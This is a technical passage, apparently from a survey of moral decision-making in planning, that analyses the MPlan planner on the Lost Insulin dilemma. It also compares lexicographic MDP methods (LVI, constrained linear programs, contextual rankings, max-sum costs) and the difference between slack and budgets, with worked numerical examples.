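Each node in the planner's graph is a state paired with a time, such as "Hal has no insulin, second hour". Every action leads to nodes one step later, so the graph has no loops, even if the agent returns to the same state. Each node holds a set of worth vectors. A worth vector describes one way of continuing from that node and has one entry for each consideration, including cost.

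Each node starts with a single vector of estimates, called a heuristic. For the insulin problem, Kolker and colleagues estimated Hal's utility at −0.4 if he waits and 0 otherwise, and Carla's at −0.1 if she loses her insulin and 0 otherwise. They assumed that the ban on stealing would hold, since Hal can always avoid stealing. Estimates should err towards optimism, because one that is too pessimistic may make the planner discard the best policy without exploring it, while one that is too optimistic only makes it explore a branch unnecessarily before correcting the estimate.

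The planner begins with the initial state alone and extends the graph in rounds. In each round it follows the actions that still look promising and updates the nodes it reaches, latest first. Updating a node is called a back-up and involves four operations:

- For every action, choose one vector at each possible next node, in every combination, and aggregate each combination into a new vector for the present node.
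- Remove the vectors that cost more than the budget.
- Remove the vectors that another vector dominates.
- Keep only the actions that produced a remaining vector.

If the node is new, the planner also adds its successors to the graph, to be explored in the next round. It stops when no promising node remains unexplored and the vectors have stopped changing. (The pseudocode prints this stopping test after the word "while", which would make the loop continue exactly when it should stop. The accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

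The planner then identifies the policies that correspond to the vectors at the initial node. It follows each policy forward to find its histories, with their worth and probability, and passes all of them to the final comparison.

### One back-up in numbers

Take Hal's two-hour problem again, with utility, the absolute ban on stealing and a cost of 100 whenever he takes the insulin. Let the budget be 40, and let waiting cost nothing. (The budgeted model requires every step to cost something, but zero keeps the sums short.)

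The planner updates the second hour first. Taking the insulin gives the vector (−5, ban broken, 100), and waiting gives (−6, ban kept, 0). Neither dominates the other.

In the first hour, taking the insulin ends the dilemma, so it produces only one vector. Waiting leads to two nodes. If Hal dies, one vector is available, with nothing further to add. If he survives, either of the two vectors from the second hour may follow. Waiting therefore gives two combinations. The first has an expected utility of −8, as worked out earlier, and an expected cost of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. The second has an expected utility of −8.4 and an expected cost of 0.

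| Vector at the first hour | Utility | Ban | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take now | −5 | broken | 100 |
| Wait, then take | −8 | broken | 40 |
| Wait twice | −8.4 | kept | 0 |

Taking now would dominate waiting and then taking, except that waiting first has a lower average cost. At the start node, the budget rules out taking now, which leaves the other two vectors.

Suppose utility and the ban share a rank. When the budget falls from 100 to 40, waiting twice still scores 0.84, but waiting and then stealing the insulin scores only 0.4, all of it from the ban. Hal should therefore wait for an hour and then steal, whereas he should have waited twice when all three policies were available. Waiting twice costs nothing, so it fits either budget. The recommendation changes because the lower budget removes the policy that had supplied utility's attacks on waiting and then stealing.

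### Why the ranking comes last

The search does not use the ranking of theories. This would waste effort if every theory had its own rank and cost did not matter, because the planner could instead narrow down the actions rank by rank, as solvers that use the ranking from the start do.

A budget makes it unsafe to rank continuations early, because the best one for the top theory may put the whole plan over budget, and the planner would then need a lower-cost one that it had already discarded. When theories share a rank, the planner also cannot calculate non-acceptability for part of a policy and pass the result back from node to node, because non-acceptability depends on complete histories and on the rival policies.

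Dominance, by contrast, can be checked at every node. If one continuation is at least as good as another on every consideration and costs no more, substituting it for the other never makes the whole policy worse on any consideration. Moral worth is assumed to be additive so that this holds.

But the policy with the lowest non-acceptability may itself be dominated. Consider three plans with the same cost, judged by utility and an absolute ban of equal rank:

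| Plan | Utility | Expected utility | Ban | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | 0 for certain | 0 | broken | 1 |
| Lawful and cautious | −1 for certain | −1 | kept | 1 |
| Lawful gamble | 0 with probability 0.9, −100 with probability 0.1 | −10 | kept | 0.1 |

Stealing has the highest expected utility, so it can be used to attack both lawful plans. The cautious plan is open to attack whatever happens, because its certain outcome of −1 is worse than stealing's outcome of 0. The gamble is open to attack only when it goes wrong. Because the gamble has the lowest score, the agent should choose it under the problem's definition, even though doing so risks a disaster to avoid a trivial loss.

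The planner excludes the gamble because the cautious plan dominates it, and the other two plans then tie at 1. This result is better than the one the definition requires, because the score ignores how much worse one outcome is than another.

Some planners compute smaller sets of policies, such as the convex coverage set, which contains only policies that are best for some choice of weights. Kolker and colleagues warn that these sets may leave out the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. The example shows that the set of undominated policies, which their own planner keeps, may leave out that policy too.

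Discarding a dominated policy can also change the scores of the others. In the earlier example with plans A, B and C, the agent chose B over A only because C was available. C had a 0.5 chance of theft there and was undominated. If we raise that chance to 0.7, B has both fewer expected thefts and higher expected utility than C, so B dominates C. If the planner scored all three plans, A would still get 1 and B would get 0.6, so the agent would choose B. But the planner discards C first, which brings A's score back down to 0.5, and the agent chooses A.

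None of this matters when the theories in the last few examples each have a different rank, because the lexicographic winner then scores 0 and no policy dominates it if ties go to the cheapest policy.

### Where the planner applies the budget

In the problem definition, the budget limits a policy's expected cost from the initial state. The printed pseudocode applies this limit at every node, which is a stricter condition.

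Suppose a first step costs 1 and leads with probability 0.1 to a state in which the agent must spend 20 more. Otherwise the agent has reached its goal. The expected cost is

$$1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3,$$

well within a budget of 10. But at the expensive state, the remaining cost is 20, so the pseudocode removes every vector there. When the planner returns to the first step, it has no vector to choose for one of the possible results and cannot form any combination. The policy disappears. If it was the only one that reached the goal within budget, the planner returns nothing, although Kolker and colleagues claim that it always finds a proper policy if one exists.

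The same line would change Hal's choice in the two-hour problem. In the second hour, stealing the insulin costs 100, more than 40, so the pseudocode removes that option. His only remaining policy is to wait twice. If the budget were applied only at the start, he would wait in the first hour and steal the insulin in the second.

When every action has only one possible result, checking the budget at every node is harmless, because the remaining cost cannot exceed the total. Under uncertainty, the check excludes any policy that might bring the agent to a state from which it expects to spend more than the budget. This limit is stricter than a limit on average cost and looser than a limit on the cost of every history. Someone might want it, but the definition describes a different limit. Applying the budget only at the initial node fixes the mismatch.

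### The extended insulin problem

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on the longer version of the Lost Insulin, which has twenty ten-minute steps. Hal dies with probability 0.6 in each step he spends without insulin. He can wait at home or go to Carla's house, with a 0.2 chance of being caught, arrested and forced to wait. At her house he searches for the insulin and may leave money for it. A large sum covers the cost with probability 0.7 and a small one with probability 0.1. Once he finds the insulin, he can take it or go home without it. Carla dies with probability 0.1 in each step she spends without her insulin. After his delivery, Hal replaces what he took.

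One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. The last two are bans on stealing, one absolute and one that permits theft with compensation. Two of the seven tests add a cost of 1 per step and a budget of 18.5. In the table, a lower rank number means higher priority.

| Theories and ranks | Hal | Carla | Ban | Non-acceptability | Policies | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
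| Carla 0, Hal 0 | −8.9312 | −1.1007 | – | 0.109 | 8 | 44.5 |
| Carla 0, Hal 1 | −10.211 | 0 | – | 0 | 8 | 44.7 |
| Hal 0, Carla 1 | −8.9312 | −1.1007 | – | 0 | 8 | 44.0 |
| Carla 0, Hal 0, absolute ban 0 | −8.9312 | −1.1007 | broken | 0.237 | 8 | 59.2 |
| Hal 0, ban unless compensated 0, Carla 1 | −8.9312 | −1.1007 | broken | 0.147 | 8 | 57.7 |
| Carla 0, with budget | −18.387 | −0.7705 | – | 0 | 4 | 43.6 |
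| Carla 0, absolute ban 0, with budget | −18.387 | −0.7705 | broken | 0 | 4 | 58.0 |

Without a budget, Hal steals unless Carla's welfare ranks above his, in which case he stays at home. Kolker and colleagues find this intuitive because his life is in greater danger than hers.

They suggest that the score of 0.109 in the first test probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their own rules exclude this. No other policy gives Hal a better expected result, so his theory cannot attack this one. The objection must come from Carla's side, and the numbers agree. To steal, Hal has to avoid arrest and survive two steps, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128. Carla then has eighteen steps to get through without insulin, so the chance that he steals and she dies is

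$$0.128 \times (1 - 0.9^{18}) \approx 0.109.$$

The absolute ban adds an objection to every theft, so the total is 0.109 + 0.128 = 0.237. The published formula leaves unclear how the program counts attacks, but this result suggests that it counts each theory once per history. Counting each history only once would have given 0.128, because Hal steals in every history in which Carla dies.

If the ban allows theft with compensation, it raises an objection only when the money does not cover the cost. With the large sum, this has probability 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038, and adding the 0.109 from Carla's objections gives a score of 0.147. However, the table ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's in this test, so Hal's theory should have blocked her objections and left a score of 0.038. The printed rank is probably a mistake, and all three theories probably had equal rank.

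### What the budget did

The value of −18.387 looks at first like a catastrophe for Hal, more than twice as bad as his result without a budget. But neither of the tests with a budget includes a theory about his welfare. The number is almost certainly the expected cost, printed in his column with a minus sign. It lies just within the budget of 18.5, and one can reconstruct it. If Hal obtains the insulin after two steps with probability 0.7 × 0.128 = 0.0896 and otherwise pays for all twenty, the expected cost is

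$$0.0896 \times 2 + 0.9104 \times 20 = 18.387.$$

Carla's result fits as well, since 0.7 × −1.1007 = −0.7705.

The factor of 0.7 suggests the following policy. Hal goes to Carla's house, and he leaves the large sum and takes the insulin only if the money turns out to cover it. Otherwise he goes home. The payment condition matters only for the arithmetic, although it looks scrupulous, because neither test includes a theory that values compensation. Carla is safest if Hal never steals, but that has a cost of 20. To bring the average cost down to 18.5, he must obtain the insulin with a probability of at least 1.5/18, or about 0.083. Stealing whenever he can gives 0.128, which is more than necessary, and stealing only if the large sum covers the insulin gives 0.0896. Whether the sum is enough is a matter of chance, so the condition provides the randomization that the model forbids, much as the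 weather did in the earlier example.

The reconstruction also indicates that the program did not apply the budget as written in the pseudocode. If Hal dies in the first step, 19 steps remain at a cost of 19, and a budget check at that node would remove every vector. He cannot obtain insulin in the first step, so all his actions carry this risk and no policy would have survived, yet the planner found four. Unless the program handles empty sets in some way the pseudocode omits, it must check the budget differently.

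Two figures remain unexplained. Hal gets −10.211 when he stays at home, but if a death counts as −10, as in the two-hour version, his result can never be worse than −10. Carla's −1.1007 is 0.0128 worse than her chance of dying accounts for, which is 0.1 for each theft. Perhaps losing the insulin counts as a small harm in itself, or the planner's start value of −0.1 was included in the result. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change which policy is best.

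### How much searching it took

The problem has 286 state-time nodes. Kolker and colleagues report the search effort for three configurations without a budget. In these, the planner expanded 243 nodes (about 85 per cent) and made 2,472 back-ups in 23 rounds. With the budget, it expanded 271 nodes (95 per cent) and made 2,822 back-ups in 21 rounds. They suggest that the cost directed the search towards Carla's house, where there are more states to explore but the values settle sooner.

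The times in the table, between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds, are averages over five runs on a 2020 laptop. Adding a ban to the two welfare theories raised the time by about a third but did not change the number of nodes or back-ups. A ban is easy to propagate backwards because it has only two values. With only utility and one ban, a node needs at most two vectors, one for the highest utility with the ban kept and one for the highest with it broken.

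Heuristic search is meant to save effort by leaving most of the problem unexplored, but here it explored nearly all of it. It may even have done more work than a simpler method. Because every action leads one step forward in time, a planner could start at the horizon and work backwards, updating each node once. That would take 286 back-ups, about a ninth of the number MPlan made in the tests without a budget. The comparison is rough because back-ups differ in how long they take, and a good heuristic might help more in a larger problem where most states are irrelevant. The experiment includes neither such a problem nor another planner for comparison, so it shows that the method runs but not that it is efficient.

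### Why larger problems are hard

If an action has four possible results, each leading to a node with eight vectors, the planner must form 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations for that action alone. Removing dominated vectors doesn't help if none are dominated. Suppose an agent has twenty steps, and in step $i$, counting from zero, it gives $2^i$ units of some good to either Hal or Carla. Every policy divides the total differently, and whatever one person gains the other loses. All 2²⁰ policies, just over a million, are therefore undominated, although the problem has only twenty decision nodes.

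The number of histories can also grow quickly. A policy with two possible results in each of twenty steps can have more than a million histories, and the final stage compares each policy's histories with those of every other policy. Merging histories of equal worth reduces the number. If all that matters is how many of the twenty steps involve a theft, a million histories become 21 cases. With several numerical considerations, fewer histories are equal in worth, so merging helps less. The insulin test was easy because at most eight policies reached the final stage and most histories end early in Hal's death.

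The code's user guide, *The Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection (MEHR) Planner*, by the GitHub user sameysimon, describes a generator of random test problems in which the states themselves multiply. With $|A|$ actions, $B$ possible results for each and a horizon of $T$, the number of states is

$$|S| = \sum_{t=0}^{T} (|A|\,B)^t.$$

Two actions with two results each and a horizon of ten give 1,398,101 states.

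Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially and recommend the planner for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. As one remedy, they propose sampling histories at random instead of listing them all. This would estimate the probability of a bad outcome fairly well, because the outcomes most likely to be missed contribute least to a policy's score. Sampling works less well for the attacks, because a history can attack another policy however improbable it is. One lucky outcome with a chance of 1 in 1,000 may raise a rival's score from 0.5 to 1. A sample of 500 histories would miss that outcome about 61 per cent of the time, so the agent's choice could change from one run to the next.

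They also suggest planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, study similar limits, but with a budget for moral reasoning instead of action. In their model, an agent that represents more people and relationships cannot look as far ahead. In one example, a content moderator wants to reduce polarisation. The best plan over two steps is to sanction two extremists and the user who connects them to moderates. Over ten steps, it is better to sanction only the extremists, because the resentment that sanctions cause takes time to spread.

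## Optimising one objective after another

MPlan applies the ranking only in its last stage, when it may already have a very large set of policies. A planner can use the ranking from the start if each objective has its own rank and is measured as a sum of costs. It finds the lowest attainable value of the first cost, keeps only the policies that attain it, then finds the lowest second cost among those, and so on down the list.

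Many of these planners also allow slack. Let $V_i^\pi(s_0)$ be the expected total of cost $i$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\delta_i \ge 0$ be the slack on that cost. Miura and colleagues define the best values in order of rank:

$$V_i^* = \min_\pi V_i^\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_j^\pi(s_0) \le V_j^* + \delta_j \ \text{ for every } j < i.$$

A policy that attains the last of these values solves the problem. If every slack is zero, it is the ordinary lexicographic winner.

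Suppose Hal ranks expected utility first and avoiding theft second. He loses 5 units of utility if he takes the insulin now, 8 if he waits and then takes it, and 8.4 if he waits twice. Without slack, he takes it now. With a slack of 3, he can lose up to 8 units, so he waits and then takes it, because this involves fewer expected thefts. With a slack of 3.4, he waits twice. Slack can therefore lead Hal to choose the middle policy, which he would not choose without slack, whichever objective he ranks first.

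Slack also handles near-ties. A slack of 0.00001 broken promises would let an agent accept a 1.001 per cent risk of breaking a promise instead of a 1 per cent risk, if this helped a million people. But the agent would also accept the extra risk to help one person, because slack permits the loss for any gain on the lower objective, whatever its size. This is reasonable if the loss is smaller than the error in the estimates, but much harder to defend if the loss is a real harm.

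### Restricting actions state by state

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced lexicographic value iteration (LVI). Ordinary value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. LVI does this for the first objective, removes actions in each state, and then does the same for the next objective with the actions that remain.

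The objectives here are rewards, so higher values are better. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the value on objective $i$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing as well as the remaining actions allow. If $A_i(s)$ is the set of actions still available when the algorithm reaches objective $i$, the next set is

$$A_{i+1}(s) = \Big\{ a \in A_i(s) : \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i \Big\}.$$

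The number $\eta_i$ is a local slack, the loss that the agent may accept in a single decision. The designer, however, usually cares about the total loss $\delta_i$. Wray and colleagues connect the two with a worst-case argument. If the agent loses $\eta_i$ at every step for ever, and later losses count for less by a discount factor $\gamma$, the total is

$$\eta_i + \gamma\eta_i + \gamma^2\eta_i + \dots = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\gamma}.$$

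Setting $\eta_i = (1-\gamma)\delta_i$ therefore keeps the total loss within $\delta_i$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of 10 allows a loss of only 0.1 in each decision. Wray and colleagues note that one can relax this bound in practice. Without discounting, as in a shortest path problem, the formula allows no local slack.

The guarantee is safe but wasteful, because few agents deviate at every step. Suppose a courier robot ranks avoiding injuries above saving time, with a total slack of 10 expected injuries per 10,000 trips. Its route offers two shortcuts. The market adds 6 injuries per 10,000 trips and saves 20 minutes, while the alley adds 5 and saves 3 minutes. LVI can only allow every shortcut whose harm is within the local limit:

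| Rule | Shortcuts taken | Added injuries | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local limit below 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Local limit from 5 to just under 6 | alley | 5 | 3 |
| Local limit of 6 or more | both | 11 | 23 |
| Best fixed plan within the total slack | market | 6 | 20 |

Dividing the slack evenly between the two decisions gives a local limit of 5, so the robot takes the alley and saves 3 minutes. With a limit of 6, the robot could use the market, but it would then take the alley too and exceed the total. No local limit produces the best plan. If the market saved 200 minutes instead of 20, LVI would still save only 3 minutes within the total slack, so the result can be worse than the best plan by any amount. The same local limit also applies in states that the agent almost never reaches, where even a large loss would hardly change the expected total.

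When the slack is zero, this difficulty disappears, at least with discounting, as the earlier theorem on strict rankings showed.

LVI also allows different rankings of objectives for different groups of states. Wray and colleagues tested it on a semi-autonomous car, using road maps of parts of ten American cities. The car can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each transition. While the driver is attentive, travel time ranks first, with a slack of 10 seconds. Once the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving ranks first. On a map of roads north of Boston Common, the policy took a more direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer one, suited to self-driving, when the driver was tired.

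For New York, with 3,608 states, LVI took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor, compared with about four for an algorithm that used a weighted sum of the two objectives. On a graphics processor, LVI took less than nine minutes. For Austin, though, LVI took more than four times as long as the weighted-sum algorithm on an ordinary processor.

Wray and colleagues also prove that sometimes no weighted sum produces LVI's policy. Their example ranks two rewards in one order in half of the states and in the opposite order in the other half, so each half needs a different weight. This is consistent with the earlier result that a large enough weight can replace a ranking in a finite problem, because that result concerned a single ranking that holds in every state.

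### A series of constrained problems

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, apply the slack to the whole policy instead of to each decision. Their method solves one constrained problem for each objective:

- Minimise the first cost without any limits, and call the result $V_1^*$.
- Minimise the second cost while the first stays within $V_1^* + \delta_1$, and call the result $V_2^*$.
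- Continue in this way, adding one limit for each objective already treated.

Each problem is a linear program over expected action counts, like the one that Svegliato and colleagues used for ethically compliant systems but without discounting. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ before it reaches a goal. The program for cost $i$ minimises $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_i(s,a)$. Visits and arrivals must balance as before. In addition, the agent must arrive at a goal exactly once, and the higher-ranked costs must stay within their slack:

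$$\sum_{g \in G}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,P(s,a,g) = 1, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_j(s,a) \le V_j^* + \delta_j \ \text{ for every } j < i.$$

Miura and colleagues give an example with only two paths to the goal. The upper path has costs (0, 1) and the lower path (1, 0), with the first-ranked cost written first, and the slack is 0.3. If the agent always takes the upper path, its second cost is 1.0. It cannot always take the lower path, because the first cost would then be 1, well over the limit. But it can take the lower path with probability 0.3 and the upper one otherwise:

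$$V_1 = 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3, \qquad V_2 = 0.7 \times 1 = 0.7.$$

The best policy is therefore randomised, and no deterministic policy does better than 1.0. LVI always returns a deterministic one. With a local slack of 0.3 it takes the upper path, and it switches entirely to the lower path when the local slack reaches 1. The courier robot can also gain from randomising. If it always uses the market and uses the alley with probability 0.8, it adds exactly 10 injuries per 10,000 trips and saves 22.4 minutes on average.

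Kolker and colleagues consider randomness unacceptable in moral decisions, but ruling it out makes the problem harder. Miura and colleagues cite a proof by Pineda and colleagues that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. For example, if the robot's route has a hundred possible shortcuts, each with its own harm and time saving, the robot must find the set that saves the most time without exceeding the slack. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. An agent that may randomise can instead take the shortcuts in order of time saved per unit of harm, starting with the highest, until it reaches the slack, using the last one only some of the time.

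*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the deterministic problem also gets harder as the number of limits grows. But optimising the objectives in ranked order always leaves a candidate for the next step, because the best solution for one objective always meets the limits for the next.

Miura and colleagues use this fact to prove that an optimal policy reaches the goal with probability 1. They make the usual assumptions for shortest path problems, except that only the first cost has to be infinite for policies that may miss the goal. The limit on the first cost then rules out such policies in every later program. Lower-ranked costs can therefore be zero or negative in loops. This is convenient because a collision penalty, for example, is zero in most states.

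The assumption about the first cost can fail when a moral objective ranks first. A robot that never leaves its depot injures nobody, so its first cost is zero rather than infinite. If every trip carries some risk of injury, staying in the depot is the best policy under the ranking. The linear program excludes this policy because it requires the agent to reach a goal. But this requirement puts the robot's job above its most important moral objective, much as the Multi-Moral SSP puts the budget above all the moral theories.

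### Searching part of the problem

The linear program has a variable for every action in every state, and most of those states may be irrelevant. Miura and colleagues therefore solve the series with I-dual, a search algorithm for constrained shortest path problems. It starts with a small part of the problem around the initial state and treats the states at the edge as temporary goals, each with an estimate of the remaining costs. It solves the linear program for this part, expands the edge states that the resulting policy reaches, and repeats until the policy reaches only real goals. If the estimates never exceed the true costs, the final policy is optimal.

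The problems in the series share the same states and actions, so work on one can help with the next. Miura and colleagues solve the first problem, which has no limits, with one of two standard search algorithms, LAO* or LRTDP. They alter the algorithms slightly to also collect lower bounds on all the costs, then use these bounds as estimates for the remaining problems.

They tested the method on three kinds of problem. In RaceTrack, a car minimises its time to the finish, then changes of velocity, then visits to unsafe locations. In the hybrid vehicle problem, the vehicle minimises travel time, then energy, then engine switching. The table gives planning times in seconds, with a slack of 0.1 for RaceTrack and 1 for the hybrid vehicle.

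| Problem | States | Full linear program | I-dual | LAO*, then I-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaceTrack, "blank" | 74,636 | 361.8 | 22.6 | 26.4 |
| RaceTrack, "sym" | 61,862 | 57.9 | 378.7 | 45.2 |
| RaceTrack, "track1" | 14,270 | 54.2 | 160.0 | 53.0 |
| Hybrid vehicle, Amherst–Northampton | 34,777 | 195.4 | 82.7 | 67.6 |

Search saves time only if it can skip most states. On the "blank" track it generated about 2,000 to 4,000 states and was more than ten times as fast as the full program. On "track1" it had to generate about half of all the states, and plain I-dual took three times as long as the full program because it solves a new linear program in every round. The better estimates from LAO* removed most of this disadvantage.

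The advantage is clearest in the third kind of problem, in which a rescue vehicle searches a grid for a survivor and minimises time first and fuel second. On a five-by-five grid the problem could have about 88 million states, and the full program solved none of the 30 random instances within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. In one setting, the search with LRTDP solved 28 of them and generated about 3,300 states on average in the instances used for comparison. In the hardest settings, the search methods solved between 17 and 21.

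Miura and colleagues also compared the quality of the exact method's policies with LVI's. In a rescue problem, LVI's results jumped suddenly as the slack changed, as in the two-path example, while the exact method traded time for fuel gradually. On the "blank" track, LVI did not give up any time to reduce the other costs, yet its values for those costs were not much worse. On the other two tracks, the two methods had similar values, though LVI's fluctuated more. Although LVI can be arbitrarily bad in theory, it usually came close to the exact method on these tracks.

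Even with exact solutions, allowing more slack on the top-priority cost can raise a lower-priority one. Suppose an agent must choose between policy X, with costs (0, 4, 2), and policy Y, with costs (1, 0, 9), and the slack on the second cost is 1. With no slack on the first cost, only X is permissible. With a slack of 1, Y is also permissible, and the lowest achievable second cost falls from 4 to 0. X now exceeds the limit of 1 on the second cost, so the agent chooses Y, and the third cost rises from 2 to 9.

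### Rankings that change with context

Knoks and Slavkovik objected that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) addresses this by extending the changing rankings of Wray and colleagues. Each state belongs to a context, and each context has its own ranking of the objectives. If a state fits several contexts, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies.

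For the drowning child, one context could cover all states in which someone's life is at risk and rank welfare above promises, while another ranked promises first. The broken promise would still count as a cost in both contexts, so the model would keep a record of what was outweighed. An exception written into the judgement function would erase it. (Rustagi and colleagues also let the rewards vary with context, so the designer would have to leave the penalty for broken promises unchanged.)

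The algorithm runs LVI once for each context, as if that context covered every state. It then builds a combined policy by giving each state the action from its own context's policy. The combined policy can make the agent loop. Suppose a warehouse robot's top priority is avoiding wet floors in one room and avoiding human workers in the next. The first room's policy may move it into the second room, and the second room's policy may move it back, so it never delivers its package.

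A checking step therefore looks for conflicts, which are states from which the combined policy has no chance of reaching the goal. If it finds any, the algorithm recomputes the policies of the lower-priority contexts while keeping the higher-priority actions fixed. If conflicts remain, it also recomputes the next context up, and so on until it has recomputed them all. This takes $O(|C|^2|S|^2|A|)$ time, where $|C|$ is the number of contexts. The guarantee of success assumes that a conflict-free policy exists. If a conflict remains after the last round, the pseudocode still returns the policy.

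Rustagi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a warehouse robot, a semi-autonomous taxi and an underwater robot that collects samples near coral. They ran 100 trials on five versions of each. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent reached its goal.

| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVI applied to the contexts in order | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Combined policies, conflicts not resolved | 88.4 | 83 | 95.2 |
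| Combined policies, conflicts resolved | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with contexts inferred from an expert | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

Resolving conflicts clearly matters, since the version that did not resolve them never reached the goal in a test with a real robot in an indoor warehouse. In the last row, the agent inferred the context of each state from ten simulated expert runs, and the taxi's result varied widely, with a reported spread of 35.65 points. Rustagi and colleagues attribute this to wrongly inferred contexts, and add that a policy without conflicts may still reach the goal with probability below 1. That cannot happen in a finite problem with unlimited time, because an agent that has some chance of reaching the goal from every state will eventually reach it with probability 1, so the failed trials probably ended too soon.

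The algorithm computes each policy as though its ranking applied everywhere, so the agent may prepare for an action that the ranking in the next context does not favour. Ecoffet and Lehman's voting agent had the same problem when it lied to the guard and then did not push the man. Who decides where one context ends and another begins is also a moral question, and Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond the technical problem.

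### When only the worst step counts

All the methods so far add up costs, but someone might instead judge a course of events by the gravest single wrong in it. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, develop a planner for such objectives with robot safety in mind. Under such an objective, the value of a policy is the expected maximum of its one-step costs. Other objectives in the same ranking can still be sums.

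The Bellman equation fails for such an objective. Suppose the agent can continue with either a gamble whose worst cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability, or a safe course whose worst cost is 6. If the agent has incurred no cost so far, the gamble is better, with an expected worst cost of 5. But if the agent has already incurred a cost of 5, the gamble leads to a maximum of 5 or 10, which averages 7.5. The safe course still leads to a maximum of 6, so it is now better. The best continuation depends on past costs, so this view violates the assumption of additive moral worth.

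Zhang and colleagues apply the usual remedy and put the relevant part of the past into the state. If $\lambda$ is the worst cost so far, the equation becomes

$$J^*(s,\lambda) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, J^*\big(s', \max\{\lambda, c(s,a,s')\}\big),$$

with $J^*(s,\lambda) = \lambda$ in goal states. The price is a larger problem, with a copy of each state for every value that $\lambda$ can take.

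This creates a new kind of loop. Once the agent has incurred a cost of $\lambda$, further steps that cost no more than $\lambda$ don't raise its worst cost. If the last step to the goal costs more, the agent can repeat those other steps for ever instead of taking it. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a horizon and a large penalty for missing it. In their first test, the penalty is a million and the ordinary costs are at most 90, which gives arrival almost strict priority over safety. The robot would accept a worst cost of 90 instead of 30 if this lowered its chance of missing the deadline by more than about 6 in 100,000.

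To apply the ranking, the method optimises the first objective, keeps the actions within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best in each state, and then optimises the next objective over those actions. LVI uses the same local restriction, so the losses can add up over time, and over a horizon of 200 steps the agent could lose up to $200\varepsilon$.

The evidence is thin so far. In the first test, a robot that sometimes slips must cross a small grid through one of two gateways, with costs of 90 and 30. Every other step costs 20. In the run shown, the robot used the gateway that cost 30. A planner that minimised the total cost might well have done the same, since the difference of 60 equals only three ordinary steps. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a planner. The second test adds a temporal logic rule, like those of Grandi and colleagues, that requires the robot to visit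 certain places in order and avoid another. This test ranks the worst cost first and the total cost second, and the robot again used the less costly gateway.

The worst-step objective is incomplete on its own as a moral view, because an agent that had stolen once could steal again without worsening its score on this objective. Ranking the total second, as in that test, fixes this by making the agent prefer the policy with fewer wrongs when the wrongs are equally grave.

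### Slack and budget side by side

Slack limits the moral loss an agent may accept to pursue other aims, while a budget limits the cost it may incur to act morally. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), however, uses the terms interchangeably. It arranges objectives in a graph and gives each link a "slack term, or equivalently budget". In that paper, a budget is the loss allowed on the higher objective, not an amount of money.

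Suppose the courier robot has four routes and must settle on one:

| Route | Injuries per 10,000 trips | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |

With injuries ranked first and a slack of 2, the robot may use route 1 or 2, and it takes the cheaper one, route 2. With a budget of 12, it may use route 2, 3 or 4, and it takes the safest one, which is also route 2. Both rules select the same route as long as nothing changes.

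If a toll adds 5 to the cost of every route, the robot still takes route 2 under the slack rule, and its owner pays the extra 5, for a total of 17. Under the budget rule, the robot can afford only route 4, and the number of injuries to pedestrians rises from 1 to 6.

Slack also has a weakness, because closing a route the robot does not use can change the route it takes. Suppose there is no toll and the robot is using route 2 when route 1 closes. The lowest attainable number of injuries rises to 1, so the limit rises from 2 to 3, and the robot switches to route 3, which is cheaper but more dangerous. Under the budget rule, it stays on route 2. Slack sets the limit relative to the best the agent can do, so some policy always meets the limit, but the limit becomes looser when the best option disappears.

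One can also rank cost first and put the slack on it. The limit is then the lowest possible cost plus the slack. This has the same form as $b = c_{\min} + m$, the version of the budget that matches Kolker and colleagues' stated meaning. With $m = 7$, the robot may spend 12 before the toll and 17 after it, and takes route 2 both times. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use lexicographic preferences with slack to reduce the harmful side effects of an agent whose model of the world is incomplete. The agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback, and the method reduced them in three test domains. In such a design, the slack on the agent's main task serves as a moral allowance.

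### Adding a cost limit to the series

The series of constrained problems can include a budget as well as a ranking. If $R(s,a)$ is the non-moral cost of an action, one adds the same condition to every linear program:

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \le b.$$

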